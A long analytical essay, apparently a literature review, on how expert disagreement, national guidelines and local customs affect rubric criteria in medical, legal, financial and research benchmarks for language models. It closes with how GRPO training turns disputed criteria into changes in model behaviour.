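Ismail and colleagues had a second clinician check each of their five rubrics for clinical defensibility, weights and missing criteria. They describe this step as turning one expert's opinion into a consensus of the specialty, which is a strong claim for a single reviewer. They don't report how many criteria the reviewers rejected or changed, though that number would have helped measure how often clinicians dispute each other's criteria.

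Comparing criteria with official guidelines gives another estimate of how many are contested. Kaul and Khurshid found that 28 of the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional contradict the guideline cited for them, and another nine cover points where the guideline notes a lack of consensus or evidence. Together these are 3.3% of the criteria. The true share could be higher, because a criterion that matches one country's guideline may contradict another's.

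### A study that would separate the causes

Borgohain and Mariathas give priority to showing physicians the same case twice, which would measure how consistently each physician grades. They also propose asking physicians to mark where a case lacks information and assigning more graders to each case. These are good proposals, but to settle the question, a study would also have to ask physicians what they think of the criterion.

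Researchers could draw 200 criteria at random from those written for individual HealthBench conversations and recruit 40 physicians from several countries to judge each one. Half would read the original conversation, and the other half would read a version that supplies the missing facts, such as the user's age, location and medical history. Each physician would say whether the reply meets the criterion and, separately, whether the criterion should count, giving a reason if it shouldn't. They would repeat both judgements a few weeks later. This would take 32,000 judgements, about half as many as OpenAI collected.

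The three causes should leave different patterns in the results.

| Main cause | Same physician, weeks later | After adding the missing facts | Opinions of the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency | Often changes the verdict | Split remains | Change between sessions |
| Missing information | Usually repeats the verdict | Split shrinks | Mostly favourable |
| Different values | Usually repeats the verdict | Split remains | Stable groups for and against |

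To check whether physicians are approving a criterion out of politeness, the researchers could show some of them a reversed version, such as "says that routine screening starts at 50" in place of "recommends starting screening at 40". If physicians approved both versions at similar rates, their approval would mean only that the criterion seemed reasonable. The researchers could also ask how many false alarms physicians would accept to find one more cancer. The answers would help show whether stable groups of physicians differ in values or have just learned different facts.

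The study would also need to record where each physician trained and now practises. Borgohain and Mariathas did not analyse the graders by country, so a disagreement between an American and a British doctor looks the same in their results as one between two doctors in the same clinic.

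## How national guidelines and local customs change the verdict

Two studies from late 2026 tested how much a patient's country matters. One graded the same chatbot answers twice, with a literal Japanese translation of HealthBench's rubrics and with rubrics that Japanese physicians had adapted. The other moved the same patients from the United States to another country and checked whether models changed their advice to match.

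### Adapting HealthBench for Japan

Hisada and colleagues began with a literal translation of HealthBench by GPT-5.5, which was told not to correct any medical content. They picked 300 conversations with patients and other lay users, mostly ones that GPT-5.5 predicted would need changes for Japan, and specialists worked on 80 of them. The final benchmark has 79 consultations and 1,022 criteria. It leaves out one of the 80 conversations, a request to translate English into French, which has no Japanese equivalent.

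For each criterion, GPT-5.5 searched the web and proposed a Japanese version, citing government agencies, medical societies and package inserts. A specialist physician then accepted the proposal (80.7% of criteria), kept the literal translation (14.5%) or wrote something else (4.4%). Two other physicians reviewed each case without knowing where the wording of each criterion came from. At least one of them asked for changes to 14.1% of the criteria left as literal translations, compared with 5.0% of those GPT-5.5 had drafted.

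Five criteria still contained foreign assumptions at that stage, though all five looked Japanese at first glance. In one, a Japanese institution's name had replaced the foreign one, but the service doesn't exist in Japan.

The team budgeted about 80 hours of physicians' time, or an hour per consultation. At that rate, adapting all 5,000 HealthBench conversations would take about 5,000 hours for each new country.

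### The same answers, graded twice

Eighteen models answered each consultation three times. Some were commercial systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, some were open models, and some had extra training on Japanese text. In 44 of the 79 consultations, the physicians had changed only the rubric, so Hisada and colleagues could grade the same answers under both versions.

A judge model sometimes changes its verdict even when the criterion hasn't changed. The team measured this noise on 183 criteria whose text and weight were the same in both versions. The judge, an open model called Qwen3.8-27B, gave a different verdict 7.3% of the time.

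| Criteria | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Same text and weight (noise) | 7.3% |
| Rephrased by GPT-5.5 without a change of substance | 10.7% |
| All criteria with changed text | 17.7% |
| Adapted to Japanese practice | 25.5% |
| Changed during the physicians' later review | 28.3% |
| Given a different weight | 51.8% |

Editing a criterion's text changed about ten more verdicts per hundred than noise alone. Some of that comes from phrasing, since rephrasing a criterion without changing its content also changed slightly more verdicts than noise did. Adapting a criterion to Japanese practice had a much larger effect.

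The 51.8% is the least reliable figure, because the physicians re-weighted only 14 criteria in the whole benchmark. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the new weights, because in at least one case the physicians edited a criterion's wording as well as reversing the sign of its points. A weight shouldn't affect whether an answer meets a criterion, but it could here because the judge sees the points beside the text.

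These rates don't apply to HealthBench as a whole, because the team deliberately chose many conversations that seemed to need adapting. The judge was checked only on the adapted rubrics, where it matched the physicians' final verdicts better than two physicians matched each other (F1 of 0.85 against 0.76). Its accuracy on the translated versions of the changed criteria is assumed.

### One answer, 0.51 or 0.84

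One consultation, originally written in Brazilian Portuguese, concerns sudden chest pain. In the Japanese version, Claude Opus 5.5 advised the user to call 119 for an ambulance, not to drive, and to consult Japan's #7119 advice line. The answer scored 0.51 under the translated rubric and 0.84 under the adapted one, although only four of the 25 verdicts changed.

Of the four, the criterion on calling an ambulance was worth the most, at nine points. The translated version required the Brazilian numbers 191, 192 or 193, so an answer could earn those points only by giving a Brazilian phone number to someone in Japan. None of the 54 answers (18 models, three attempts each) did so. Under the adapted rubric, 48 of the same answers earned the points, and the other six recommended an ambulance or an emergency department without giving the number to call.

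Hisada and colleagues set out to adapt every consultation to Japan, so the new rubric suits only users in Japan. A Japanese speaker in São Paulo would still need the Brazilian number.

The translated rubric also took off points because the answer didn't tell the user to take aspirin. Whether the answer should have done so can't be looked up like a phone number. Aspirin helps in many heart attacks but can do harm if the pain has another cause, such as a tear in the aorta, so the advice depends on how one weighs the two risks before anyone has made a diagnosis.

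### Why the ranking hardly changed

None of this was visible in the leaderboard. The mean score across the 18 models rose from 0.424 to 0.451. Of the 153 pairs of models, 139 kept their order between the two rankings and 14 swapped. This gives a Kendall's tau, a measure of how similarly the rankings order the models, of (139 − 14) / 153 = 0.817. The top two models and the bottom three kept their ranks.

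A criterion that every model fails can't change their ranking. Under the translated rubric, all 18 models missed the same nine points for the ambulance, which lowered every score. Changes can also cancel out within a consultation, when an answer gains points on one adapted criterion and loses them on another. On the 44 consultations with unchanged conversations, the mean score rose by only 0.018, which is within the margin of error. Averaging over all consultations dilutes any remaining change. The 0.33 that Claude's answer gained in the chest-pain case adds about 0.004 to a mean over 79 consultations.

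A ranking also doesn't show how far apart the models' scores are. Claude Opus 5.5 stayed second and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, stayed third from the bottom, but the gap between their scores grew from 0.20 under the translated rubric to 0.30. The translated rubric had understated how much better Claude Opus 5.5 was at answering people in Japan.

The translated rubric might be good enough for a buyer choosing between models, but it would mislead a hospital in Osaka that wanted to know whether a model's advice suits its patients, or a developer who used the verdicts for training.

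### Defects that aren't regional

The adapted rubrics also fix faults that would matter in any country. The physicians' review flagged 67 items, and Hisada and colleagues traced about a third of them to HealthBench itself. Some were slips, such as a criterion that took 8 points off an answer for telling the user to follow the dispatcher's instructions and stay on the line. Another offered 10 points for "incorrectly" stating that an unknown herbal mix can't definitely cure migraines, although the statement is correct. Another consisted only of the unfinished sentence "Uses heavily technical terms like."

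In a consultation about leg cramps, one criterion gave 10 points for advising urgent care if there were signs of a blood clot, and another took 10 points off for failing to give that advice. A single omission therefore made a difference of 20 points. The physicians deleted the duplicate.

The rubric for a consultation about postnatal depression rewarded and penalised similar advice. The user was breastfeeding, took the antidepressant sertraline and felt groggy. The rubric gave 7 points for suggesting that she split or skip a dose when tired, and took off 10 for recommending such changes without advising her to ask her psychiatrist first. (Hisada and colleagues summarise this as a conflict over stopping a medication, but the criteria concern splitting and skipping doses.) Saying that she must always see a doctor before changing her schedule could avoid the 10-point penalty, but would lose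 8 points under a third criterion. The same rubric gave 5 points for suggesting caffeine against drowsiness and took off 9 for recommending more caffeine while breastfeeding.

Hisada and colleagues attribute the contradictions to merging several physicians' criteria. If so, the contradictions reflect disagreement between physicians rather than slips like the unfinished sentence. At least one physician apparently thought it reasonable for a tired mother to skip a dose, and at least one thought it dangerous. The Japanese reviewers settled the caffeine question with a limit of about 200 to 300 milligrams a day. They made the sertraline criteria consistent by taking the cautious side of a contested question, changing the +7 to −10 because patients who stop an antidepressant without consulting a doctor risk withdrawal and relapse.

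The literal translation keeps all these faults, so the difference between the two sets of scores reflects both repairs and regional adaptation. To separate them, the team had two language models classify each change. The models labelled 335 criteria as adapted to Japan, 58 as general improvements and 231 as changes of wording only, and disagreed on another 148. On the Japan-specific criteria with negative points, answers were penalised 7.1 percentage points less often after adaptation (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 11.7). Regional assumptions therefore seem to affect scores separately from the repairs, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

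### Moving the patient to another country

*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, mostly by researchers at Google, compares the American and International editions of BMJ Best Practice. The International edition draws on British, European, Australasian and other guidelines as well as American ones. For 82 topics covered in both editions, the Gemini 3.8 Flash model searched for differences that would change a doctor's decision, ignoring those in spelling, units or drug names. It turned them into 731 scenarios, each with an American and an International version.

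In one scenario, a 46-year-old woman has type 2 diabetes and a 4.5% risk of heart attack or stroke over ten years. American guidance recommends a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, for everyone aged 40 to 75 with type 2 diabetes. British guidance recommends routinely offering one when the ten-year risk reaches 10%. The right answer is therefore to start the drug under American guidance and to hold off under British guidance.

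Seven Gemini models answered every scenario, with the patient's country in the prompt, and Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the answers on a four-point scale. The table shows the share of answers that got the top grade, averaged over the seven models. The first two rows are calculated from the differences that the researchers report.

| What the model could consult | American version | International version | Gap |
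|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 69% | about 58% | 11.1 points |
| Web search | about 69% | about 62% | about 6.5 points |
| The edition for the patient's country | 82.4% | 77.0% | 5.4 points |

Searching the web helped the models with International patients but made almost no difference with American ones. Reading the right edition helped much more with both groups. When given the wrong edition, such as the American text for a patient in Britain, every model did worse than with no text.

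Nearly a quarter of the International answers were still inadequate with the right edition. Each topic is a long document with rules for many kinds of patient, and in the study's other tests the models did better with a short extract than with the full text.

### Outdated guidance

The same researchers tested what happens when guidance changes over time. The publisher revised 283 American topics between December 2025 and September 2026, and in 140 of them the revision changed what a doctor should do. They built 630 scenarios from these changes.

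Without help, the models followed the new guidance 70.9% of the time. Web search raised that by 4.6 percentage points, and giving them the revised text raised it by 15.0. With the old text, every model did much worse than it had without help.

One scenario describes a 57-year-old man with slightly raised blood pressure and an 8.4% risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years. Older American guidance recommended medication at a risk of 10% or more, and the 2025 guidance lowers the threshold to 7.5%. A rubric based on the older guidance would still give points for advising him to change his diet and wait. If half of revised topics contain a change like this within nine months, a rubric without dates can quickly become wrong. Hisada and colleagues give similar examples from Japan, where the hypertension guideline changed in 2025 and the rules on catch-up HPV vaccination in 2026.

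### What the American advantage shows

The 11.1-point gap is good evidence that these models lean towards American practice, because the American and International versions describe the same clinical problem and the prompt states the country. When the models got an International case wrong, the researchers sometimes found that they had used local terms, such as Britain's emergency number 999, but applied American criteria for a diagnosis or treatment. The Japanese reviewers had found the same fault in rubric criteria that attached a local name to a foreign rule. The tendency is only partial, since the models followed the International guidance more often than not, though they did so less often after reading the American edition.

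*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* suggests that the models lean that way because they learn mainly from American medical text. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't vary the training data to test it. Later training on American doctors' preferences could have the same effect. Some of the International advice may also be harder to follow. A doctor using the British rule on statins has to calculate a risk score first, whereas the American rule needs only the diagnosis and the woman's age. That would help explain why a gap of 5.4 points remained even when the models were given the right text.

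The grading could also contribute. The researchers checked their Gemini judge against physicians on other scenarios but not on the regional ones, and it may share the biases of the Gemini models it grades. Only Google's smaller models were included.

Hisada and colleagues have some evidence that training data matters. Two versions of Qwen3-8B with further training on Japanese text met 17 to 18 percentage points more of the Japan-specific criteria than the original model did. With the 32-billion-parameter model, the gains were only 6 to 8 points. Nobody has run the reverse experiment of training a model on less American medical text.

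Neither study covers poorer countries in much detail, though Mutisya and colleagues expect the worst mismatches there. Both editions of BMJ Best Practice mainly reflect rich health systems, and Japan's health system is also rich.

### Facts, policies and customs

Some regional differences are matters of fact, such as Japan's ambulance number (119) or the ingredients in a particular cough syrup. A developer can look these up, and a criterion that contradicts them is wrong for users in that region.

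Others are policies that a panel or a government chose, such as the age at which Britain first invites women for a mammogram, the British threshold for statins and the Japanese stages of high blood pressure. Anyone can look up the policy, but choosing it involves values. The two rules on statins, for example, imply different views of how small a risk justifies taking a pill every day.

Customs are harder to record than guidelines because often no organisation has issued them. In some countries, families commonly expect to hear about a cancer diagnosis before the patient does, and may ask the doctor to soften or withhold it. American doctors generally expect to tell the patient directly. A criterion such as "advises the son to let his mother hear her diagnosis" would therefore look like good practice to one physician and an intrusion to another. Zheng and colleagues had Chinese physicians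 write criteria from local practice as well as from guidelines, so a custom can enter a rubric even if no document sets it out.

Traditional medicine is the best-documented local custom. Kampo is a Japanese form of herbal medicine that developed from Chinese medicine. According to *Machine Learning-based Models for Outpatient Prescription of Kampo Formulations*, surveys have found that more than 80% of Japanese physicians use it, and 13.5% of the people in one insurance database received a prescription for it within a year. Ikuno notes in *An Empirical Approach to Curriculum Mapping in Traditional Kampo Medicine Education* that the International Classification of Diseases recognises Kampo.

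The evidence for Kampo, Japan's traditional herbal medicine, is mixed. *Use of Kampo Diagnosis in Randomized Controlled Trials of Kampo Products* reports that Japan has approved 148 formulas for prescription. It adds that the approvals between 1967 and 1986 were based not on clinical evidence but on a consensus document by the drug industry's federation, under government supervision. Researchers have since tested some formulas in trials. An answer that many Japanese doctors might give would therefore fail a criterion like "does not recommend herbal products without strong trial evidence". Those doctors and the criterion's author could agree on what the trials found and still disagree about how much evidence a treatment needs.

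Some benchmarks test traditional medicine by its own standards. *CMB* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) makes traditional Chinese medicine an integral part of a Chinese medical test. *Language and cultural bias in AI* (Zhu, Mou and colleagues, 2024) compares models from different countries on the subject and argues for localised ones. Hisada and colleagues also cite KampoBench, a 2026 benchmark with physician-reviewed rubrics on Kampo. A high score on such tests shows knowledge of the tradition, but it doesn't settle whether a model should suggest a herbal formula to a patient who hasn't asked for one. The answer to that could differ between Tokyo and Chicago.

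Nobody seems to have measured how often customs change verdicts. The Google team looked only for clinical differences, such as those in tests, thresholds, drugs, doses and surgery, so a disagreement about whom to tell would not appear in its scenarios. In JHealthBench-L, the classifying models labelled 36% of the accuracy criteria as adapted to Japan, but only 11% (8 of 75) of the communication criteria, where one would expect customs to matter. HealthBench's advice on communication may already suit Japan well, or the process may have left foreign customs in place, because GPT-5.5 had instructions to preserve the intent of each criterion and specialists mostly accepted its drafts. Physicians most often recorded guidelines (19 cases), drugs and devices (15), and care pathways (14) as their reasons for revising a case.

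### Whether locally settled criteria are contested

One can object that most of these examples have little to do with disputed criteria. No Japanese doctor disputes that 119 is the number for an ambulance, and a Brazilian phone number in a rubric for Japan is a mistake. On this view, the studies show that developers apply good criteria in the wrong place, and a jurisdiction field would fix that without a theory of disagreement. The Japanese reviewers approved 93.6% of the criteria, which seems to support this view.

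The objection is right about matters of fact, which probably account for a good part of the changed verdicts in JHealthBench-L. The 17.7% figure is not the share of criteria that embody disputed values.

The approval rate is weaker support than it looks, because the reviewers saw criteria that a specialist had already corrected. Hisada and colleagues don't treat the rate as a measure of independent agreement. When the same physicians judged whether answers met the criteria, they agreed on 75.6% of the verdicts.

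Naming the country in every criterion would not resolve every dispute. The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force and the American College of Physicians both issue guidance for the United States, but they disagree about when to start mammograms.

A jurisdiction field could do harm if it were applied to customs. If a developer marked the criterion "involves the family before discussing a serious diagnosis" as applying to one country, the rubric would reward a model for treating every user there the same way, including a woman who wants to hear her results alone. A criterion that rewards asking patients what they want to know and whom they want to include would suit both her and a patient who prefers to leave the matter to her children.

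## Disputed criteria in science and in professional and personal advice

Competent people also disagree about criteria outside medicine, though less often where an answer can be calculated. In law and finance, a statute or regulation may establish the rule but leave open what a client should do about it, and for much personal advice there is no rule at all.

### What ProfBench asks of scientists

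*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) contains 80 tasks in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting, collected from 38 professionals in eight countries. Each task took 10 to 20 hours. For each task, one professional wrote the question and 15 to 59 criteria, justified each criterion, and then graded three models' answers. A reviewer with experience in the field commented at every stage. The team, at the chip company Nvidia, banned the use of language models in this work.

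Anyone who knows the field can check many of the science criteria with a calculator. For example, one chemistry task asks about neutralising a mixture of acetic and formic acid, and a criterion requires a final pH of 9.05 ± 0.05. The standard formulas give 9.05, so the author's only real choice was how large an error to allow.

ProfBench probably contains fewer disputes than scientists meet in their own work. Wang and colleagues consider originality too subjective to measure, so they asked for questions that don't need creative answers. That leaves out much of what researchers argue about, such as which problems are worth studying. A competent scientist could still challenge some of the criteria.

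### Claims, methods and importance

One chemistry criterion requires an answer to identify "the mechanism of the ylide formation as SN2 substitution". The ylide here is a reactive phosphorus compound that chemists make in two steps. First, a phosphorus compound replaces bromine in another molecule in an SN2 substitution, producing a salt. A strong base then removes a hydrogen ion from the salt, leaving the ylide.

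A model's answer described both steps. The human grader passed it, but the judge model failed it because the step that forms the ylide isn't a substitution. Wang and colleagues count this as the judge's mistake, but the judge's chemistry agrees with the textbooks, and only an inaccurate answer can earn the points if the criterion is read literally. The criterion is badly worded rather than contested, because the question can be settled with a textbook.

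A claim in one of the finance tasks is harder to settle. It concerns IFFIm, an organisation that raises money for vaccines by selling bonds backed by governments' pledges. The criterion requires an answer to note that strong donor support, a robust risk framework and proven impact are all "necessary to replicate the IFFIm model". But IFFIm is a single case, so its history can show that all three conditions were present, not that it would have failed without one of them. An economist could reasonably argue that the pledges alone would have been enough.

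Some criteria prescribe a method. Another chemistry criterion requires an answer to propose making isopropyl bromide by reacting isopropanol with phosphorus tribromide in diethyl ether. Chemists can also make it from isopropanol and hydrobromic acid. An experiment could show which route yields more, but the choice also depends on cost, equipment and which hazards the chemist would rather handle.

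If the question prescribed the reagents, this criterion would only check whether the answer followed instructions. Wang and colleagues don't give the judge the question, so it can't check whether that is the case. They argue that their detailed questions make an answer less likely to lose points for using a valid alternative. In the case they describe, the judge failed an answer that did use the required route, because the answer named the solvent elsewhere in the text.

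A preference for one method over another is easier to defend when the task is to replicate a study than when it is to design a new experiment, because a replication has an original to follow. PaperBench, which Wang and colleagues compare with their own benchmark, tests whether models can reproduce published machine-learning research. If the original researchers used a particular control group or statistical test, the replication should use it too, even if another researcher would have chosen differently.

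Rubrics for research reports include judgements of importance. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has 2,593 criteria for 101 questions on subjects from machine learning to shopping. To illustrate its criteria on references, it suggests that a good summary of recent findings on large language models would cite key papers such as "Attention is All You Need". That paper introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and few researchers would deny its importance. But it came out in 2017, so a writer could reasonably leave it out of a summary of recent findings. Citation counts measure a paper's influence, which doesn't settle whether this summary should cite it.

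Examples like this make grading more consistent. When Sharma and colleagues added short examples to their criteria, agreement between the judge models and people rose by one to four points. The examples give graders something definite to look for, but they also show graders which papers the criterion's author thinks matter. When a language model rewrote and expanded the criteria, agreement fell by 15 to 22 points, so even a paraphrase can change what a criterion rewards.

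*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ResearchQA, a set of 21,400 questions across 75 fields that takes many of its criteria from published review articles. Readers can trace the judgement that a finding is important to the review it came from, though other authors might have covered different findings. Some of ResearchQA's criteria come from a model's own knowledge instead, so readers have no review to consult.

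Judgements of importance also go out of date. In September 2026, *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) still used the original criteria and weights from ResearchRubrics. That keeps scores comparable over time, but machine learning moves fast, and a list of key papers from 2025 may already be missing some.

### What the agreement figures measure

As with HealthBench, most published agreement figures for these rubric sets measure agreement on whether an answer meets a criterion. Only two of the figures below measure agreement on the criterion itself.

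| Rubric set | Question | Who answered it | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProfBench | Does the answer meet the criterion? | Professionals in the same field | Kappa 0.91 |
| PRBench (law and finance) | Does the answer meet the criterion? | Pairs of professionals | Kappa 0.59 |
| ResearchRubrics | Does the answer meet the criterion? | People and judge models | Macro F1 0.72–0.76 |
| ResearcherBench (AI research) | Does the answer meet the criterion? | Two judge models | Kappa 0.53 |
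| CompareDR (research reports) | Should the criterion stay, change or go? | Three reviewers | Unanimous 93.0% of the time |
| PRBench (law and finance) | Is the criterion sound and relevant? | An expert other than the author | 93.9% approval |

ProfBench's high kappa is plausible for criteria that require a particular number. But reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement, though not necessarily because they disputed the science. In Wang and colleagues' example, the reviewer asked a physicist to repeat definitions so that each criterion could stand alone.

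The reviewers in *CompareDR* (2026) independently decided whether to retain, revise or remove each candidate criterion. They all agreed on 93.0% of the decisions, split two to one on 6.5% and chose three different actions on 0.5%. The 93.0% includes unanimous votes to revise or remove a criterion, so it isn't an approval rate. Reviewers may also have voted to revise a criterion only because it was unclear.

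*Autorubric* (2026) suggests that judges may disagree most about critical analysis. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to grade reports on 65 questions about AI research. Experienced researchers wrote the criteria and assigned 3 points to a core finding and 1 to a nice-to-have detail. The two models disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts about critical analysis, but on only 14% to 15% of those about depth or about listing the required items. Checking that a report lists five methods is easier than checking that it analyses them critically. Researchers might show the same pattern, but a comparison of two language models can't establish whether they do.

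### Defending a client who filmed the police

Chen and colleagues cite PRBench as an example of rubrics based on professional standards. Some of its criteria are based on such standards, but others record how one professional would handle the case.

Akyürek and colleagues publish one such case in full. Police in New Hampshire searched a man's house without a warrant, and he recorded an officer on his phone. The officer arrested him in his driveway, and prosecutors charged him with felony wiretapping because the video had sound. His lawyer asks for the best strategy before trial.

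Several of the 23 criteria concern points of law that anyone can look up. An answer earns 10 points for citing *Glik v. Cunniffe*, a 2011 federal appeals decision about filming the police, and 8 for recognising that New Hampshire's Supreme Court requires a knowing intent to break the law for a wiretapping charge. The question names the state, so the jurisdiction is clear.

Another criterion deducts points from an answer that mentions defences such as suppression of evidence (asking the judge to exclude evidence that the police obtained illegally). The criterion's author rated this "Critically Detrimental", a label that PRBench uses only for errors that make an answer invalid, harmful or unethical. The deduction is between 8 and 10 points. The author may have thought that stock defences would distract from a strong constitutional argument.

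A second defence lawyer could write the opposite criterion. The prosecution needs the video, and the police may have taken it from the client's phone. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Riley v. California* (2014), police have generally needed a warrant to search the phone of someone they arrest. If they had no warrant, a judge might exclude the video. American courts usually expect lawyers to raise such objections before trial, which is the stage the question asks about. The same rubric gives 6 points for saying that searching the house may have been illegal.

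Suppose two otherwise identical answers each earn 120 of the roughly 155 available points, but only one also recommends a motion to suppress. If the first lawyer deducts 9 points for that recommendation and the second awards 9, the answer with the motion scores 111 from the first lawyer and 129 from the second, while the other answer scores 120 from both.

| Rubric | Constitutional arguments only | Same, plus a motion to suppress |
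|---|---|---|
| First lawyer: −9 for mentioning suppression | 120/155 = 0.77 | 111/155 = 0.72 |
| Second lawyer: +9 for recommending it | 120/164 = 0.73 | 129/164 = 0.79 |

The court's rules give the deadline for the motion, and police records would show whether the officers had a warrant for the phone. But no rule settles whether a lawyer should file a doubtful motion alongside a strong one. Some lawyers raise every argument that might work, so that they can use it on appeal. Others worry that weak arguments will make the judge sceptical of the good ones.

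The rubric also gives 3 points for suggesting that the lawyer present his arguments to the prosecutor before filing to dismiss the charge. This could end the case early, but it could also help the prosecutor. Another criterion gives 9 points for arguing that the indictment is invalid if it doesn't allege a knowing intent, and a prosecutor who hears that argument in advance can prepare a corrected indictment. Experienced lawyers could disagree about whether the risk is worth taking.

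An answer earns 8 more points for predicting that the charge will probably be dismissed. A more cautious lawyer might instead give points for warning that *Glik* concerned a man who filmed an arrest in a public park, and that state courts generally don't have to follow federal appeals decisions. The confidence of the lawyer who wrote the rubric also affects the weights. Four criteria, together worth about a fifth of the points, reward versions of the argument that the officer couldn't expect privacy, although PRBench instructs rubric writers not to repeat criteria.

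### Risk tolerance in a finance rubric

In the finance case that Akyürek and colleagues publish, the user asks how a bank can keep its liquidity coverage ratio above the legal minimum during a market shock without forced asset sales. The ratio divides the assets that the bank can quickly turn into cash by the net cash it would expect to pay out over 30 days of stress. The user also asks for early warning triggers and exact steps.

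Regulators define the ratio, so the 10 points for stating the formula are uncontroversial. Another criterion gives 7 points for using the bank's prearranged borrowing in "the correct order". In that order, the bank draws same-day funds first, and borrows overnight or for a week only if it still needs to.

Another treasurer could reverse that order. Lenders may pull back as a crisis gets worse, so borrowing for a week at the start protects the bank against losing access to funds. But the bank would also pay interest on money it may not need. The regulatory minimum doesn't determine how much the bank should pay for that protection. An otherwise perfect answer that recommends borrowing for a week first would lose 7 of 124 points, or about 6%.

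Another criterion in the same rubric handles risk better. It gives 10 points for at least three numerical warning triggers and offers examples, such as a ratio within 10 percentage points of the minimum, but doesn't require those numbers. A cautious treasurer could set the alarm at 20 points above the minimum and a bolder one at 5, and both would pass. The answer still has to include specific figures that the bank can act on.

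*FinResearchBench II* (2026) selects criteria without experts. It starts with a large pool of candidate criteria for 104 financial questions, then uses language models to keep those that give consistent results and separate strong systems from weak ones. In a sample check, the models graded much as human experts did. But a criterion that rewards disputed advice could pass this filter. If half the systems recommend paying off a mortgage early and half recommend investing the money, a criterion that rewards either choice will separate them very well, whether or not that choice is better advice.

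### When to refer, and when to be direct

PRBench's legal criteria include a risk and ethics category, which covers disclaimers "where necessary" and limits on practising law without a licence. A jurisdiction's rules determine who may practise law there, but not how many disclaimers a chatbot's answer needs.

Whether a response should recommend seeing a professional depends partly on who is asking. Non-experts are the intended users for 47% of PRBench's legal questions and 26% of its finance questions. A tenant may need to be told to see a lawyer, but for the New Hampshire defence lawyer that advice would only take up space.

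The relative weight given to caution and practical help can also affect which model scores best. Among the leading models of 2025, Grok 4 Fast Reasoning was well ahead on the legal criteria for risk and ethics, while GPT-5 scored highest on practical utility. If a developer gave disclaimers more weight, GPT-5's overall lead would shrink.

A referral isn't always good advice, even for a non-expert. Suppose a tenant in England asks how to recover £400 of her deposit, and a criterion gives points for telling her to consult a solicitor. The solicitor's fee could exceed £400, and England's deposit protection schemes offer free help with disputes. Another adviser might therefore take points off an answer that recommends a solicitor without mentioning the schemes. Checking the scheme's website can settle most of this disagreement, because it explains who can use the service.

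Everyday questions often have no such source. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to change careers to "something with strong future growth", and say that a model must clarify the person's criteria and explore several paths. Many careers advisers would do the same, but others might suggest two promising jobs straight away, because people often find out what they want by reacting to a concrete idea. Labour statistics can show which occupations are growing, but not how much income the person is willing to risk for a more interesting job.

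Sharma and colleagues define an expert as someone with a strong background in science or engineering and skill in designing tasks. These experts chose subjects they knew, but weren't necessarily specialists in them. That may be enough to write criteria for questions about shopping, but it gives less reason to trust a criterion about how to advise someone on a major decision.

The rubrics also include implicit criteria, which cover what a well-informed person would expect without the user asking for it. A rubric writer's opinion can easily enter these criteria. Implicit criteria and criteria on combining information together accounted for 45% to 50% of the failures in the three research systems that Sharma and colleagues tested.

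Mental-health advice raises a similar problem about how direct to be. A man might write to a chatbot three weeks after his divorce to ask whether he should phone his ex-wife. He feels low, but he is sleeping and working normally and has no thoughts of harming himself. One answer advises him to wait a month and explains why. Another helps him work out what he hopes the call would achieve and leaves the decision to him.

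A person-centred therapist, who generally avoids telling clients what to do, might write the criterion "−5: tells the user whether to call". A more directive counsellor might write "+5: gives a clear recommendation", because the man asked a plain question and may feel brushed off if he doesn't get an answer. Both could cite textbooks from their own tradition.

If the man had said that he was planning to end his life, both counsellors would probably want the answer to direct him to urgent help, as guidance on suicide prevention recommends. Without such a statement, they might disagree about whether the answer should suggest that he see his doctor. Diagnostic manuals require at least two weeks of symptoms for major depression, but they also require several symptoms that he hasn't described. One counsellor might consider the visit a sensible precaution, while the other might think that suggesting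 it treats ordinary sadness as an illness.

Trials that compare kinds of therapy usually measure the effect of a course of sessions with a therapist who gets to know the client, so they provide little evidence on whether a chatbot that replies only once should tell this man to make the call.

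## Whether training spreads the criterion author's opinion

A disputed criterion affects only the score when a rubric grades a finished model, but it may change the model itself if a developer trains on that score. For example, if a counsellor writes the criterion "gives a clear recommendation" for one question about a divorce, training on it could make a chatbot more directive with everybody. Whether that happens depends partly on how training uses the score.

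### How GRPO turns scores into training

Of the 19 rubric-based methods that Shan and Shao compare, eight use GRPO and a ninth extends it. Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, point out one practical attraction. Because GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, the developer doesn't need a second model to estimate how well each answer should have scored. Each round of training has four steps:

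1. The model writes several answers to one prompt, often eight or sixteen.
2. A judge scores each answer against the rubric.
3. The program works out each answer's advantage, which shows how far its score lies above or below the group's average.
4. The program adjusts the model to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. A larger advantage gives a stronger push.

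The formula in the third step is

advantage = (answer's score − group's mean score) ÷ group's standard deviation

where the standard deviation measures how widely the group's scores spread.

Suppose the model writes four answers to the 42-year-old woman. Two are like Answer A (start screening at 40) and score 0.80, and two are like Answer B (routine screening from 50) and score 0.33. The mean is 0.57. Every score is 0.23 from the mean, so the standard deviation is 0.23 and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1.

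This is why reducing the disputed criterion's weight has no effect when A and B are the only answers. Lowering it from 7 points to 1 changes the scores to 0.67 and 0.56, but the standard deviation also shrinks, to 0.06, so the advantages stay the same.

Some variants of GRPO leave out the division. In those variants, the advantages would be plus or minus 0.23 at the original weight and plus or minus 0.06 at the lower one, so lowering the weight would make the push towards 40 about a quarter as strong.

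The lower weight also matters in standard GRPO once the answers differ in other ways. In the next group, all four answers explain the benefits and harms, but only two ask about family history.

| Answer | Advantage if the starting age is worth 7 points | Advantage if it is worth 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Start at 40, asks about family history | +1.31 | +1.26 |
| Start at 40, doesn't ask | +0.53 | −0.63 |
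| Routine from 50, asks about family history | −0.53 | +0.63 |
| Routine from 50, doesn't ask | −1.31 | −1.26 |

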